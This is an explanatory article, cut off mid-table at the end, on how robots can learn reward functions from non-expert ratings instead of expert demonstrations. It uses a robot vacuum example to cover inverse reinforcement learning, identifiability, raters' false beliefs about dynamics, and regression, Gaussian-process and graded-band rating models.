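# Learning Robot Reward Functions from Non-Expert Ratings Instead of Expert Demonstrations

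## Why a robot might learn from ratings rather than demonstrations

In reward learning, a robot infers what a person wants from that person's feedback, so nobody has to write the goal down as a formula. The person may demonstrate a task, choose the better of two attempts, or score a single attempt. Someone who could never steer or program the robot can still watch an attempt and score how well it went. But the score depends on what the person thinks the robot could have done, and people who do not know robots are often wrong about that.

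### A vacuum cleaner as a decision process

A robot vacuum cleaner might work in a flat with a bedroom, a kitchen and a living room. Engineers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the robot's current action. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) build the model from five parts: states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor.

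A state is everything relevant at one moment, such as the vacuum's position, its battery charge and which patches of floor are still dirty. An action is something the vacuum can do next, such as drive forward, turn or head for the dock. The dynamics, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Driving forward nearly always works on carpet, but on a slippery floor the vacuum may stay where it was. The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives each state, or each state and action, a number for how desirable it is to the person. One household might assign +1 to each newly cleaned patch and −5 to knocking over a plant.

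A recorded run of the vacuum is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, and a short piece of one is a segment. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later ones discounted:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, three steps that each clean one patch have a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return. Researchers often model people with a softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so it picks better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones.

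The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's choices and the dynamics' responses:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Someone watching from the sofa sees only the product. If the vacuum turns back at a doorway, that may be a poor choice or a sensible response to a floor it cannot handle, and nothing in the recording settles which.

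Writing the reward function $R$ by hand is harder than it looks. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) hand-coded one for a robot hand that had to pick up a small cardboard box weighted with metal bars. Their formula rewarded a target total force at the fingertips. The robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it in its original orientation, which the experimenters also wanted and which is hard to express through fingertip forces.

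### Learning from demonstrations, and what they cost

The usual solution to this problem is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from demonstrations, trajectories that a person produces to show how to do the task. In the standard version, the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the behaviour, $R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, and the algorithm looks for weights $w$ under which the demonstrator's policy earns at least as much reward as any other. Many sets of weights pass that test (all zeros always does), so each algorithm adds a rule for choosing among them. The inference assumes that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes an early neural-network version that learns to assign high reward to whatever the expert did and lower reward to everything else. Later methods tolerate some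 error, but the survey still lists imperfect experts among the field's central concerns. If a householder steers a robot vacuum by joystick and keeps scraping the skirting board, one of the older methods will tend to reward the scraping.

Good demonstrations are also hard to get, partly because of the robot's body. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), another survey, notes that people struggle to control machines with many joints and non-human shapes. The robots in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) have two arms with seven joints each. A demonstrator has to specify the configuration of the entire arm at every moment, consistently in space and time, and not just the position of the hand. People can instead demonstrate with their own bodies, but then someone has to translate their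 motion into motion the robot can execute. *HumanoidUMI* (2026), a paper on collecting data for humanoid robots, describes this step as still difficult for precise whole-body work.

Some tasks are also too hard for the demonstrator. Daniel and colleagues give the example of teaching a robot to throw a basketball, where the teacher may first have to get good at throwing with the robot's controls. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, make the same point about flying a simulated helicopter, and add that a person who cannot fly one may still be able to tell good flying from bad.

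Demonstrations also take time to record. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), controlling the robot remotely took two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstration, or 38 episodes, per person-hour. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports that one remote-controlled demonstration takes about 48 seconds, including resetting the scene, so 150 take two hours.

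The argument about time is weakening, though, because the same two papers also show faster ways to collect demonstrations. In the first, one person filming their own hands produced 214 episodes per person-hour. In the second, about a minute of human effort and two and a half hours of mostly automatic processing turned one filmed example into 2,000 robot episodes. Neither method helps when the person cannot do the task by hand. The case for ratings therefore depends more on the skill that demonstrations require and the differences between human and robot bodies than on saving time.

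### Ratings, comparisons and the people who give them

A rating is a score or grade that a person gives to a single trajectory or segment, such as "seven out of ten" or "good". A comparison, which many papers call a preference, is a person's choice of the better of two trajectories. Both ask only for judgement, but a comparison conveys at most one bit of information, while a choice among five grades can convey up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Comparisons are also purely relative. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that someone shown two bad attempts can pick the better one but cannot report that both are bad. Daniel and colleagues chose ratings, but acknowledge that people judge better in relative than in absolute terms. Ratings can therefore also contain more error than comparisons.

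A non-expert rater can judge the robot's behaviour but need not know how the robot works or be able to demonstrate the task. Papers use the term "expert" differently. Jain and colleagues define an expert as someone who can demonstrate the best trajectory. Their non-experts can only improve on what the robot proposes, and they did so by re-ranking or correcting trajectories, not by rating them. Daniel and colleagues call their rater an expert in evaluating the task rather than performing it, so the same person could be a non-expert under Jain and colleagues' definition.

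### From single actions to graded segments

Early methods used ratings of single actions. In Knox and Stone's TAMER framework, a trainer watched a program act and pressed one key to approve or another to disapprove. Nine people trained a program to play Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car to rock itself out of a valley. On each task, at least a quarter of the trainers could not program. By their third game, the Tetris programs cleared about 66 lines on average. That was faster progress than any earlier method Knox and Stone found, although programs that searched over policies for thousands of games eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. In the car task, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

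TAMER's trainers already consider what an action leads to when they press a key, so their key presses are not rewards in the sense defined above. For example, a trainer might approve when the vacuum turns towards its dock on a low battery, even though turning cleans nothing. Knox and Stone therefore had their program choose the action it predicted would earn the most approval right away, without adding up future approval. This works for training behaviour, but it does not recover a reward function that a second robot with different dynamics could reuse.

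Daniel and colleagues had a person rate whole grasp attempts, rather than individual actions, on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. A statistical model related those ratings to the forces at the fingertips. The model also estimated its own uncertainty, so the robot could request a rating only when it was likely to improve the model's estimate. In three trials, the robot learned to grasp the weighted box from 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial took more ratings because a thumb joint failed partway through and the robot had to find another grip.

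Comparisons then became the main approach in much of the field. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained neural networks on non-experts' choices between pairs of short behaviour segments, and produced complex new behaviours from about an hour of human time. White and colleagues brought ratings back in work that first appeared in 2023. They kept the neural network and the short segments but asked for one grade per segment, from a scale of two or more classes. Their rating model, the assumed formula linking a rating to the rater's reward function, divides possible returns into bands and makes each grade most probable when the segment's return falls in its band. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argued that this treats grades as unrelated labels, and added a version that fits them as numbers. Kharyal, Muslimani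 and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, dropped the bands and used only the order of the grades.

These methods differ in how they map a return to a rating, but none of their formulas includes a term for the rater's beliefs about the robot.

### When the rater is wrong about the robot

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, show how ratings can be wrong, using the example of a vacuum cleaner that handles most floors but may get stuck in a hardwood room because the floor is too slippery. If the living room has a hardwood floor, cleaning the rest of the flat and skipping that room is about the best the vacuum can do. A user who does not know about the hardwood problem thinks it ignored the biggest job in the flat and gives it a low rating. If the vacuum instead gets stuck in the living room and slowly manages to clean it, a user who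 thinks it was built to clean one room at a time may rate it too highly.

In both cases the user judged sensibly, given a false belief about how the vacuum behaves. The user's believed dynamics are the dynamics they think the robot has. Most reward learning makes the matched-dynamics assumption, that the believed dynamics equal the true ones. Under that assumption, a low mark for skipping the living room can only mean that the user would rather have the vacuum risk getting stuck than leave that room dirty. The learned reward function then puts far too much weight on the living room, and the undeserved high mark increases that weight further. A vacuum trained on the result would drive onto the hardwood. Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL, tries to avoid this by estimating the reward function and the believed dynamics together.

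They describe such ratings as "biased (not just noisy)", and the difference decides whether collecting more ratings helps. Write a rating as

$$y = g(\tau) + b(\tau) + \varepsilon,$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the rating the trajectory would get from a rater who knew the true dynamics and made no slips. The term $\varepsilon$ is random error: a distracted moment, a generous mood, a finger on the wrong key. It is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and it averages out over many ratings. Daniel and colleagues assumed error of this kind, with a mean of zero. The term $b(\tau)$ is systematic error, which depends on features of the behaviour, such as whether the vacuum skipped the living room, and does not average out.

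Suppose the skipping run deserves 8 out of 10, but the user's false belief lowers their average rating to 4, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. The average of 100 independent ratings will be close to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong score. Adding the neighbours' ratings helps if their false beliefs differ and cancel out, but not if everyone looks at the vacuum and makes the same guess about hardwood.

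How much damage this does is partly a mathematical question. Researchers can derive from a rating model which reward functions the ratings could identify and how a given error shifts the estimate, but the results hold only for raters who behave as the model describes. They can also run experiments with simulated raters, which are programs that produce ratings from a known reward function, and measure directly how far the learned reward is from the true one. These programs make only the kinds of errors the programmer included, and the one Daniel and colleagues wrote added only random error.

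In studies with real people, by contrast, the errors are genuine, but nobody has the true reward function to check against, which is why Daniel and colleagues sorted their robot's grasps by hand into failed, mediocre and good. To test whether beliefs themselves change judgements, experimenters can randomly assign people different beliefs about the same robot, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Several of the key human experiments collected comparisons or corrections instead of ratings, so applying their results to ratings requires assuming that a false belief distorts a score in much the same way as it distorts a choice.

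## What a rating reveals about a reward function that a demonstration does not

Even if a person knows exactly how the robot works and never makes a mistake, their demonstrations and ratings carry different information. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the robot could have taken. The choice is evidence that one trajectory is better than all the others from the same start, but it doesn't rank the others. A rating places a single trajectory, good or bad, on a scale, so the learner can compare any two rated trajectories.

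### The price of a scratch

Say a household wants its vacuum to finish quickly without scratching the furniture, so that the return of a cleaning run is

$$G = -\text{minutes} - k \times \text{scratches}.$$

The number $k$ is how many extra minutes the household would accept to avoid one scratch. Its true value is 5, which the vacuum has to work out. Only four runs are possible:

| Run | Minutes | Scratches | Return | Return if $k = 5$ |
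|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | $-10$ | $-10$ |
| B | 6 | 1 | $-6 - k$ | $-11$ |
| C | 4 | 3 | $-4 - 3k$ | $-19$ |
| D | 14 | 0 | $-14$ | $-14$ |

A perfect demonstrator would produce A. For A to beat B, $-10$ must exceed $-6 - k$, so $k$ must be more than 4. Beating C only requires $k$ to be more than 2, and A beats D whatever $k$ is. So the demonstration shows only that $k$ exceeds 4, and repeating it adds no information. A value of 500 fits the demonstration as well as 5 does. Learning 500 when the true value is much lower would be harmless in this flat, but in a flat where avoiding one scratch takes an extra hour, the vacuum would spend the hour.

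Suppose the household also ranks D below B. Then $-14$ is less than $-6 - k$, so $k$ is less than 8. This upper limit comes from comparing two runs that a good demonstrator would never produce. The complete ranking (A, B, D, C) only tells us that $k$ is between 4 and 8.

Ratings can determine $k$ exactly if they are a linear function of return, $y = a + bG$, even if the learner doesn't know $a$ or $b$. Suppose the household gives A a 7, B a 6.5 and D a 5. D took four minutes longer than A and scored two points lower, so each minute lowers the rating by half a point. B finished four minutes sooner than A, which would have raised its rating to 9 without the scratch. The scratch therefore lowered it by 2.5 points, as much as five extra minutes would, so $k = 5$. C's rating can test the linearity assumption. It should be 2.5, and if the household gives C a 4, the ratings are not linear.

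This arithmetic gives the exact $k$ only if that linearity holds. If the step from 6 to 7 means more to the household than the step from 5 to 6, the arithmetic gives the wrong $k$.

### What unlimited data could settle

Identifiability concerns what a learner could infer from unlimited data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of people's choices identifiable if infinite, exhaustive data from it are enough to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one, even if the two functions assign different values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data by finding which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged.

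Data based on the returns of whole trajectories cannot reveal one kind of change to the reward function, called potential shaping. This change adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. For the vacuum, this might mean a bonus for entering the kitchen and an offsetting penalty for leaving. Over an endless trajectory, the additions cancel except for a term $-\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state, so all returns stay the same if $\Phi$ is zero at every start. Potential shaping is harmless because it never alters which policies are best, whatever the dynamics.

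Skalse and colleagues show that if a learner knew the exact return of every possible trajectory, which would be an ideal rating, this ambiguity would be the only one left, apart from the rewards of moves that can never happen. With linear ratings, not knowing $a$ and $b$ adds only a change of units and a constant, which are also harmless. Optimal demonstrations leave the reward function much more ambiguous. They show which actions are best in the states a perfect demonstrator visits, but not by how much. In other states, the rewards can take almost any values, as long as leaving the demonstrated path never becomes attractive.

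People's choices can reveal more about a reward function when they make mistakes. If a person chooses between A and B by a softmax rule based on their returns, they will pick A about 73% of the time if $k$ is 5 and 95% of the time if $k$ is 7, so the frequencies reveal $k$. The same holds for demonstrators who follow a softmax policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states that if people see the whole trajectory, their choice probabilities in comparisons determine every return up to a constant. But as Skalse and colleagues point out, this relies heavily on the exact form of the errors. Recovering magnitudes from comparisons therefore requires an assumption about how people err, and recovering them from ratings requires an assumption about how people use the scale.

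Reward magnitudes matter when outcomes are uncertain. A shortcut that takes 7 minutes and causes a scratch half the time would have an expected return of $-7 - k/2$, which beats A only if $k$ is under 6. An error-free ranking of the four runs left $k$ anywhere between 4 and 8, so it does not settle whether to take the shortcut. The linear ratings give $k = 5$, so the shortcut's expected return is $-9.5$, slightly better than A's.

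### When ratings inherit the advantage of comparisons

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the step from "more than 4" to "between 4 and 8". It proves that, with unlimited data, comparisons across all trajectories leave a strictly smaller set of possible reward functions than optimal demonstrations do. An optimal demonstration implies only comparisons between the demonstrated trajectory and others from the same start. A full set of comparisons includes all of those, and also ranks the inferior trajectories against each other and compares trajectories with different starts.

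The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the answers contain no errors, and all the data come from one environment. It also requires at least one pair of trajectories, such as B and D, whose order the demonstrations do not imply.

Larian and colleagues did not analyse ratings, but the result also holds for them under the further condition that a higher return always gets a higher rating. Any two ratings then give the result of the corresponding comparison. The scale need not be linear, but it must have enough points to give each different return its own rating, so a five-point scale is too coarse if there are more than five different returns.

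Tied ratings can lose the information that a demonstration supplies. Suppose the household uses only three grades, and calls A and B "good", D "fair" and C "poor". A and B now have the same grade, so the learner can't conclude that $k$ exceeds 4. The best lower limit comes from C scoring below D, which puts $k$ above 3⅓. The upper limit is still 8. The demonstration and the grades each rule out values that the other allows, so using both restores the range from 4 to 8. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces ambiguity when neither makes the other redundant.

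A tie is more informative if the learner knows where the grades begin and end. If "good" means a return of $-12$ or better and "poor" means below $-16$, then B's grade implies that $k$ is at most 6, and C's implies that $k$ is more than 4. This range is tighter than the one the full ranking gave. In practice, the learner usually has to estimate these boundaries from the ratings as well.

No kind of feedback can reveal a preference that makes no difference in the environment where the feedback is collected. In a flat with nothing to scratch, every run has zero scratches, so even a million perfect ratings would leave $k$ unknown. Larian and colleagues prove this in general and show how common it is. Across 200 small grid layouts, optimal demonstrations sometimes narrowed the reward weights to a small range and sometimes left a wide range possible. Collecting feedback in a second flat can therefore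 help more than collecting more in the first.

### What one answer is worth

When feedback is limited, demonstrations narrow down the reward function more than other kinds of feedback. Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback in one small grid and measured what share of the possible reward weights remained. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every amount of feedback. A single demonstration ruled out all but a small fraction of the weights, because it contrasts the chosen action with every alternative at every state it visits. Comparisons came close only with 15 to 20 answers.

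That experiment did not include ratings, but one rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits of information, while a comparison of two runs can carry at most one. If a person watches ten runs once each and rates them evenly across the five grades, the ratings order 40 of the 45 possible pairs. Ordering all ten runs by comparisons can take 22 or more answers, each of which requires judging two runs.

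Real raters may fall well short of the maximum. If 80% of runs get a 4 and the other four grades share the rest equally, a rating on a five-point scale carries about 1.1 bits instead of 2.3. Some of those bits may also reflect the rater's mood instead of the reward. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the standard way to separate the two:

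$$\text{information gained} = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{reward}),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The second term is how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew the reward function. A hundred-point scale gains little over a ten-point one if the rater cannot reliably tell a 73 from a 76.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues used graded comparisons instead of ratings to test whether finer answers help. People watched two trajectories and moved a slider to show how much better one was. If the person makes no errors, a slider position between the two ends gives the difference in return relative to that person's own scale, whereas a plain choice gives only its sign. A position at either end gives only a lower limit on the difference, and a rating scale has the same problem when two excellent runs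 both get a 10.

In a driving simulation, the learned weights aligned better with the true ones after twenty slider answers (0.86, where 1 is perfect) than after twenty three-way choices between "this one", "that one" and "about equal" (0.77). In two studies with 18 and 14 people teaching a robot to serve drinks, slider answers also produced reward functions that better predicted the participants' later slider answers. However, participants found the three-way choice slightly easier, and their scores for the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly between the methods. Participants also always had a second trajectory for comparison, which someone giving a rating does not.

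### Finding good behaviour in the first place

People can only rate what the robot already does. If a robot vacuum has never found its way out of the bedroom, a person can rate every attempt 1 out of 10 without conveying where the kitchen is, but could show it the route with one demonstration.

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) compared demonstrations with ratings on six simulated tasks, using a program to generate both. They learned a reward function from each, trained a policy on it, and scored the policy on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a near-optimal policy trained on the true reward. The number of demonstrations or ratings is in brackets.

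| Task | Demonstrations | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 (1) | 58.8 (64) |
| Grid with a cliff | 80.4 (1) | 41.1 (64) |
| Grid with a trap | 46.5 (1) | 60.4 (64) |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | 99.7 (4) | 99.2 (256) |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 97.4 (4) | 100.0 (256) |
| Landing a spacecraft | 115.7 (32) | 56.6 (256) |

A single demonstration beat 64 ratings on the sparse grid, where few states give a reward. In such a task, many failed attempts earn the same return, so their ratings hardly distinguish them. Ratings did better on the grid with a trap, where one good path reveals little about which places to avoid.

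In the grid with a cliff, the ratings produced a reward function slightly closer to the true one overall than the demonstration did (a distance of 0.593 against 0.651), but a far worse policy. A demonstration concentrates its information on the states that a good policy will visit, so it can produce good behaviour from a reward function that is wrong almost everywhere else. Those errors matter when the robot has to leave its usual path because the floor or the furniture has changed.

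Even skilful demonstrations can also misrepresent what people want from a robot. Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people preferred autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they themselves drove. Someone rating the car's driving can express that preference directly.

### Starting with a demonstration and refining it

DemPref, which Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, uses demonstrations to find roughly the right reward function and then comparisons to refine it. The reward is a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \Phi(\tau)$, where $\Phi(\tau)$ now stands for the feature totals of a trajectory. Before any data, all weights within a fixed range are equally likely. The demonstrations $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n$ then change the probabilities to

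$$P(w \mid \tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_i w \cdot \Phi(\tau_i)\Big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more trust in the demonstrator. Next the robot looks for two trajectories whose comparison should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible, shows them to the person, updates the probabilities and repeats. In the scratches example, a demonstration of A would point to a high $k$, and asking about B and D would then cap it.

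The formula is only a rough guide because it omits a term comparing each demonstration with the available alternatives. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) similarly objects that methods that turn ranked demonstrations into a few comparisons ignore that a demonstration is also better than trajectories outside the set.

Even so, one demonstration replaced many comparisons in simulation. To match what DemPref learned from one demonstration and ten comparisons, a method using only comparisons needed 30 in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a robot arm. But in the reaching task, where good demonstrations were hard to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than one because they made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

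Palan and colleagues then had 15 people teach a real Fetch robot to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations and ordinary IRL, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged significantly more often that the DemPref robot had done the task better. In several cases, the IRL robot had put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that it did not try to reach the target when the obstacle was closer than before. This is the same failure as a vacuum that takes $k$ to be 500. But DemPref was not significantly easier to use, and people complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

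Bıyık and colleagues later replaced the rule for choosing questions because the old one could give the highest score to a pair of identical trajectories. They also proved that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last, because the robot can use them to choose better questions. The argument applies to any feedback the robot actively requests, so it should hold for ratings too, although both DemPref studies used comparisons.

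### Where the dynamics enter each signal

A demonstration depends on the dynamics even when the demonstrator understands them perfectly. Suppose one household assigns +2 to a vacuum passing a vase cleanly and −8 to hitting it, which happens one time in five. The expected reward is zero, the same as for a household indifferent to both outcomes, so the two households would demonstrate the same behaviour. In a flat where the vacuum hits the vase half the time, the expected rewards would be −3 and 0, and the right behaviour could differ. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave a reward function learned from demonstrations essentially unconstrained wherever the dynamics change. It arises only when rewards depend on the resulting state as well as on the state and action. Ratings of actual runs can avoid the problem because a rater sees the clean passes and the collisions separately.

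A demonstrator's false beliefs make matters worse because they change the actions. Suppose someone steering the vacuum chooses the six-minute route because they think it never scratches anything, and produces B. A learner that makes the matched-dynamics assumption infers that they preferred B to A, and therefore that $k$ is below 4, which rules out the true value.

Someone rating the same run can see the scratch and mark the run down. If the rating depends only on what happened, the rater's beliefs about the dynamics do not matter. They do matter when the rater judges the vacuum's choices, but they then affect only the rating, whereas the demonstrator's false belief changed the trajectory itself. For example, a rater who thinks a clean six-minute run was possible may mark A down for taking too long, perhaps below B, and the learner again infers that $k$ is below 4.

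Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer a demonstrator's believed dynamics, $\tilde T$, from their actions. They assume that the person follows a softmax policy which would be nearly optimal if those beliefs were true:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp \tilde Q(s,a), \qquad \tilde Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

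Here $\tilde Q(s,a)$ is the value the person expects from an action, and $\tilde V(s')$ is the value they expect from the next state onwards. The next state comes from $\tilde T$, not from the true dynamics.

Different combinations of reward and belief can explain the same actions. The person who drove B might not care about scratches, or might not have expected one. Reddy and colleagues therefore fit $\tilde T$ on tasks whose reward they already know before inferring the reward of a new task. One known task is not enough, because a person who believed that every action leads straight to the goal might behave the same way. Using several tasks with different goals rules out such explanations. The method can also assume that the person expects only next states that some action could really produce.

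In a simulated grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) failed to recover the reward from demonstrators with false beliefs. A two-step method that first inferred those beliefs and then used them in IRL succeeded. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play a game in which they landed a spacecraft at one of nine known sites. The players crashed often, and their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. A program then used the inferred beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go, and chose actions that would get there under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results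 are good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but the researchers could not check them against what the players actually believed, and they did not try to infer unknown rewards from real people.

Ratings have the same ambiguity as demonstrations, and they may give a learner less information to resolve it. A demonstration of a hundred steps contains a hundred choices, each shaped by what the person expected to happen next, while a rating of the same run is a single number.

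## Models that treat a rating as a report of return

A program can learn from "seven out of ten" only if someone specifies how a person arrives at that number. The simplest rating models let the rating $y$ depend only on the return of the run that the person watched:

$$P(y \mid \tau) = P(y \mid G(\tau)).$$

The learner looks for the reward function whose returns best explain the ratings. Models of this kind differ in how they define the points on the rating scale and in the errors they allow for.

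### Fitting the scores as numbers

Regression takes the scores at face value. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, train a neural network $\hat r$ on scores from 1 to 10 by minimizing

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big(y_i - \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2,$$

the average squared gap between a segment's score and the sum of its predicted rewards. Squared error suits a rater whose slips raise scores as often as they lower them, because the best fit to many ratings of similar segments is their average.

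If the task has a limited number of states and actions, learning the reward from ratings becomes ordinary least squares. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) lists the unknown reward of each state-action pair in a vector $r$ and the number of times a trajectory visited each pair in a vector $d$. The return is then $d \cdot r$, so each rated trajectory gives one noisy linear equation, and enough varied trajectories determine $r$.

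The household with the scratched furniture rated runs A, B and D at 7, 6.5 and 5. These ratings imply that a scratch counts the same as five minutes and that run C should get 2.5. Suppose the household dislikes giving low marks and gives C a 4. A least-squares fit to all four ratings then gives about 4.2 minutes per scratch. Every fitted score is within about 0.2 points of the actual one, so the learner could easily treat the effect of this reluctance as random error.

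The formula also has no constant term, which matters when runs differ in length. Scores run from 1 to 10, so the predicted rewards of even the worst 50-step segment must add up to about 1, an average of 0.02 per step. A vacuum that maximizes such rewards may collect more reward by wandering than by returning to its dock. Adding a free constant to the formula helps only if the rated segments differ in length, because otherwise a constant and a small bonus on every step fit the ratings equally well.

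### Regression that estimates its own uncertainty

Daniel and colleagues described each grasp of their robot hand by a few features $o$, the forces at the fingertips, and modelled the rating as

$$y = f(o) + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \beta).$$

They did not choose a formula for $f$. Instead they gave it a Gaussian process prior, which treats the values of $f$ at any set of grasps as jointly normal and makes them more alike the closer the grasps are:

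$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(o), f(o')\big) = \theta_0^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert o - o' \rVert^2}{2\theta_1^2}\right).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is how much $f$ varies overall and $\theta_1$ is the distance over which a rating remains informative. The program estimates both, along with the error variance $\beta$, from the ratings. For a new grasp it then computes a mean and a variance,

$$\mu(o) = c^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(o) = \theta_0^2 - c^\top K^{-1} c,$$

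where $c$ holds the covariances between the new grasp and the rated ones, and $K$ holds the covariances among the rated ones with $\beta$ added along the diagonal.

Suppose that $f$ has a standard deviation of 500 points before any ratings arrive, that rating errors have a standard deviation of 100, and that the rater gives one grasp 600. The predictions for other grasps are:

| Distance from the rated grasp | Predicted value | Standard deviation |
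|---|---|---|
| 0 | 577 | 98 |
| $\theta_1$ | 350 | 402 |
| $3\theta_1$ | 6 | 500 |

The robot uses the standard deviation to choose which grasps to ask about. After each round of attempts, a rule picks one grasp from those already made, because the robot does not know how to produce a given pattern of forces. In the grasping experiment, the rule picked the grasp most likely to beat the best-rated one by a set margin. The robot then asked for a rating only if the grasp had none yet and $\sigma(o)/\sqrt{\beta}$ exceeded a threshold of 3. In the table, that ratio is about 1 for the grasp already rated and 4 for one at distance $\theta_1$, so only the second is high enough for the robot to ask for a rating.

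With a rule of this kind, the robot can still ask about grasps that it will never try again. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of the work, introduces a rule based instead on how much a rating is likely to change the policy.

The function $f$ scores a whole attempt, so it models the return without dividing credit among individual moments. Its ability to transfer depends on the features. Because fingertip forces mean much the same for different objects, ratings of the weighted box were enough to teach the robot to grasp a wooden pestle without further ratings.

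The 2,000-point rating scale had far more levels than people can distinguish. Daniel and colleagues cite a review by the psychologist George Miller, in which people could convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, or roughly 3 to 15 distinguishable levels, about a stimulus that varied in one dimension. People can distinguish more levels when a stimulus varies in more dimensions, but much of the difference between a 640 and a 650 is still likely to be noise, which the model has to account for in $\beta$.

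### Grades as bands of return

When raters choose from a few named grades, it is harder to justify treating the grades as equally spaced, because "good" may not exceed "fair" by as much as "fair" exceeds "poor". White and colleagues therefore treat each grade as a range of returns and estimate the boundaries of the ranges.

Their program first rescales the predicted returns $\hat G$ of all rated segments to run from 0 to 1:

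$$\tilde G(\tau) = \frac{\hat G(\tau) - \min \hat G}{\max \hat G - \min \hat G}.$$

It then sets the boundaries between grades, $0 = B_0 \le B_1 \le \ldots \le B_n = 1$, to match how often the rater used each grade. If a rater calls three of ten segments poor, five fair and two good, the program sorts the segments from lowest to highest predicted return. It puts one boundary halfway between the third and fourth, and the other halfway between the eighth and ninth. A strict rater and a lenient one therefore get different boundaries. This step matches only the proportions, so a segment may still land in a different band from the grade the rater gave it.

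The probability that the rater gives grade $i$ is

$$Q_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{-\kappa(\tilde G - B_i)(\tilde G - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\kappa(\tilde G - B_j)(\tilde G - B_{j+1})}},$$

where $\kappa$ (written $k$ in the paper) is larger for a more consistent rater. The exponent is positive only when the return lies between the two boundaries, so the band that contains the return always has the highest probability.

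Take three grades of equal width, with boundaries at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, a normalized return of 0.5 and $\kappa = 10$. The exponents are −0.83, 0.28 and −0.83, and their exponentials are 0.43, 1.32 and 0.43. Dividing by the total of 2.19 gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. Other values of $\kappa$ describe very different raters:

| $\kappa$ | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
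| 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
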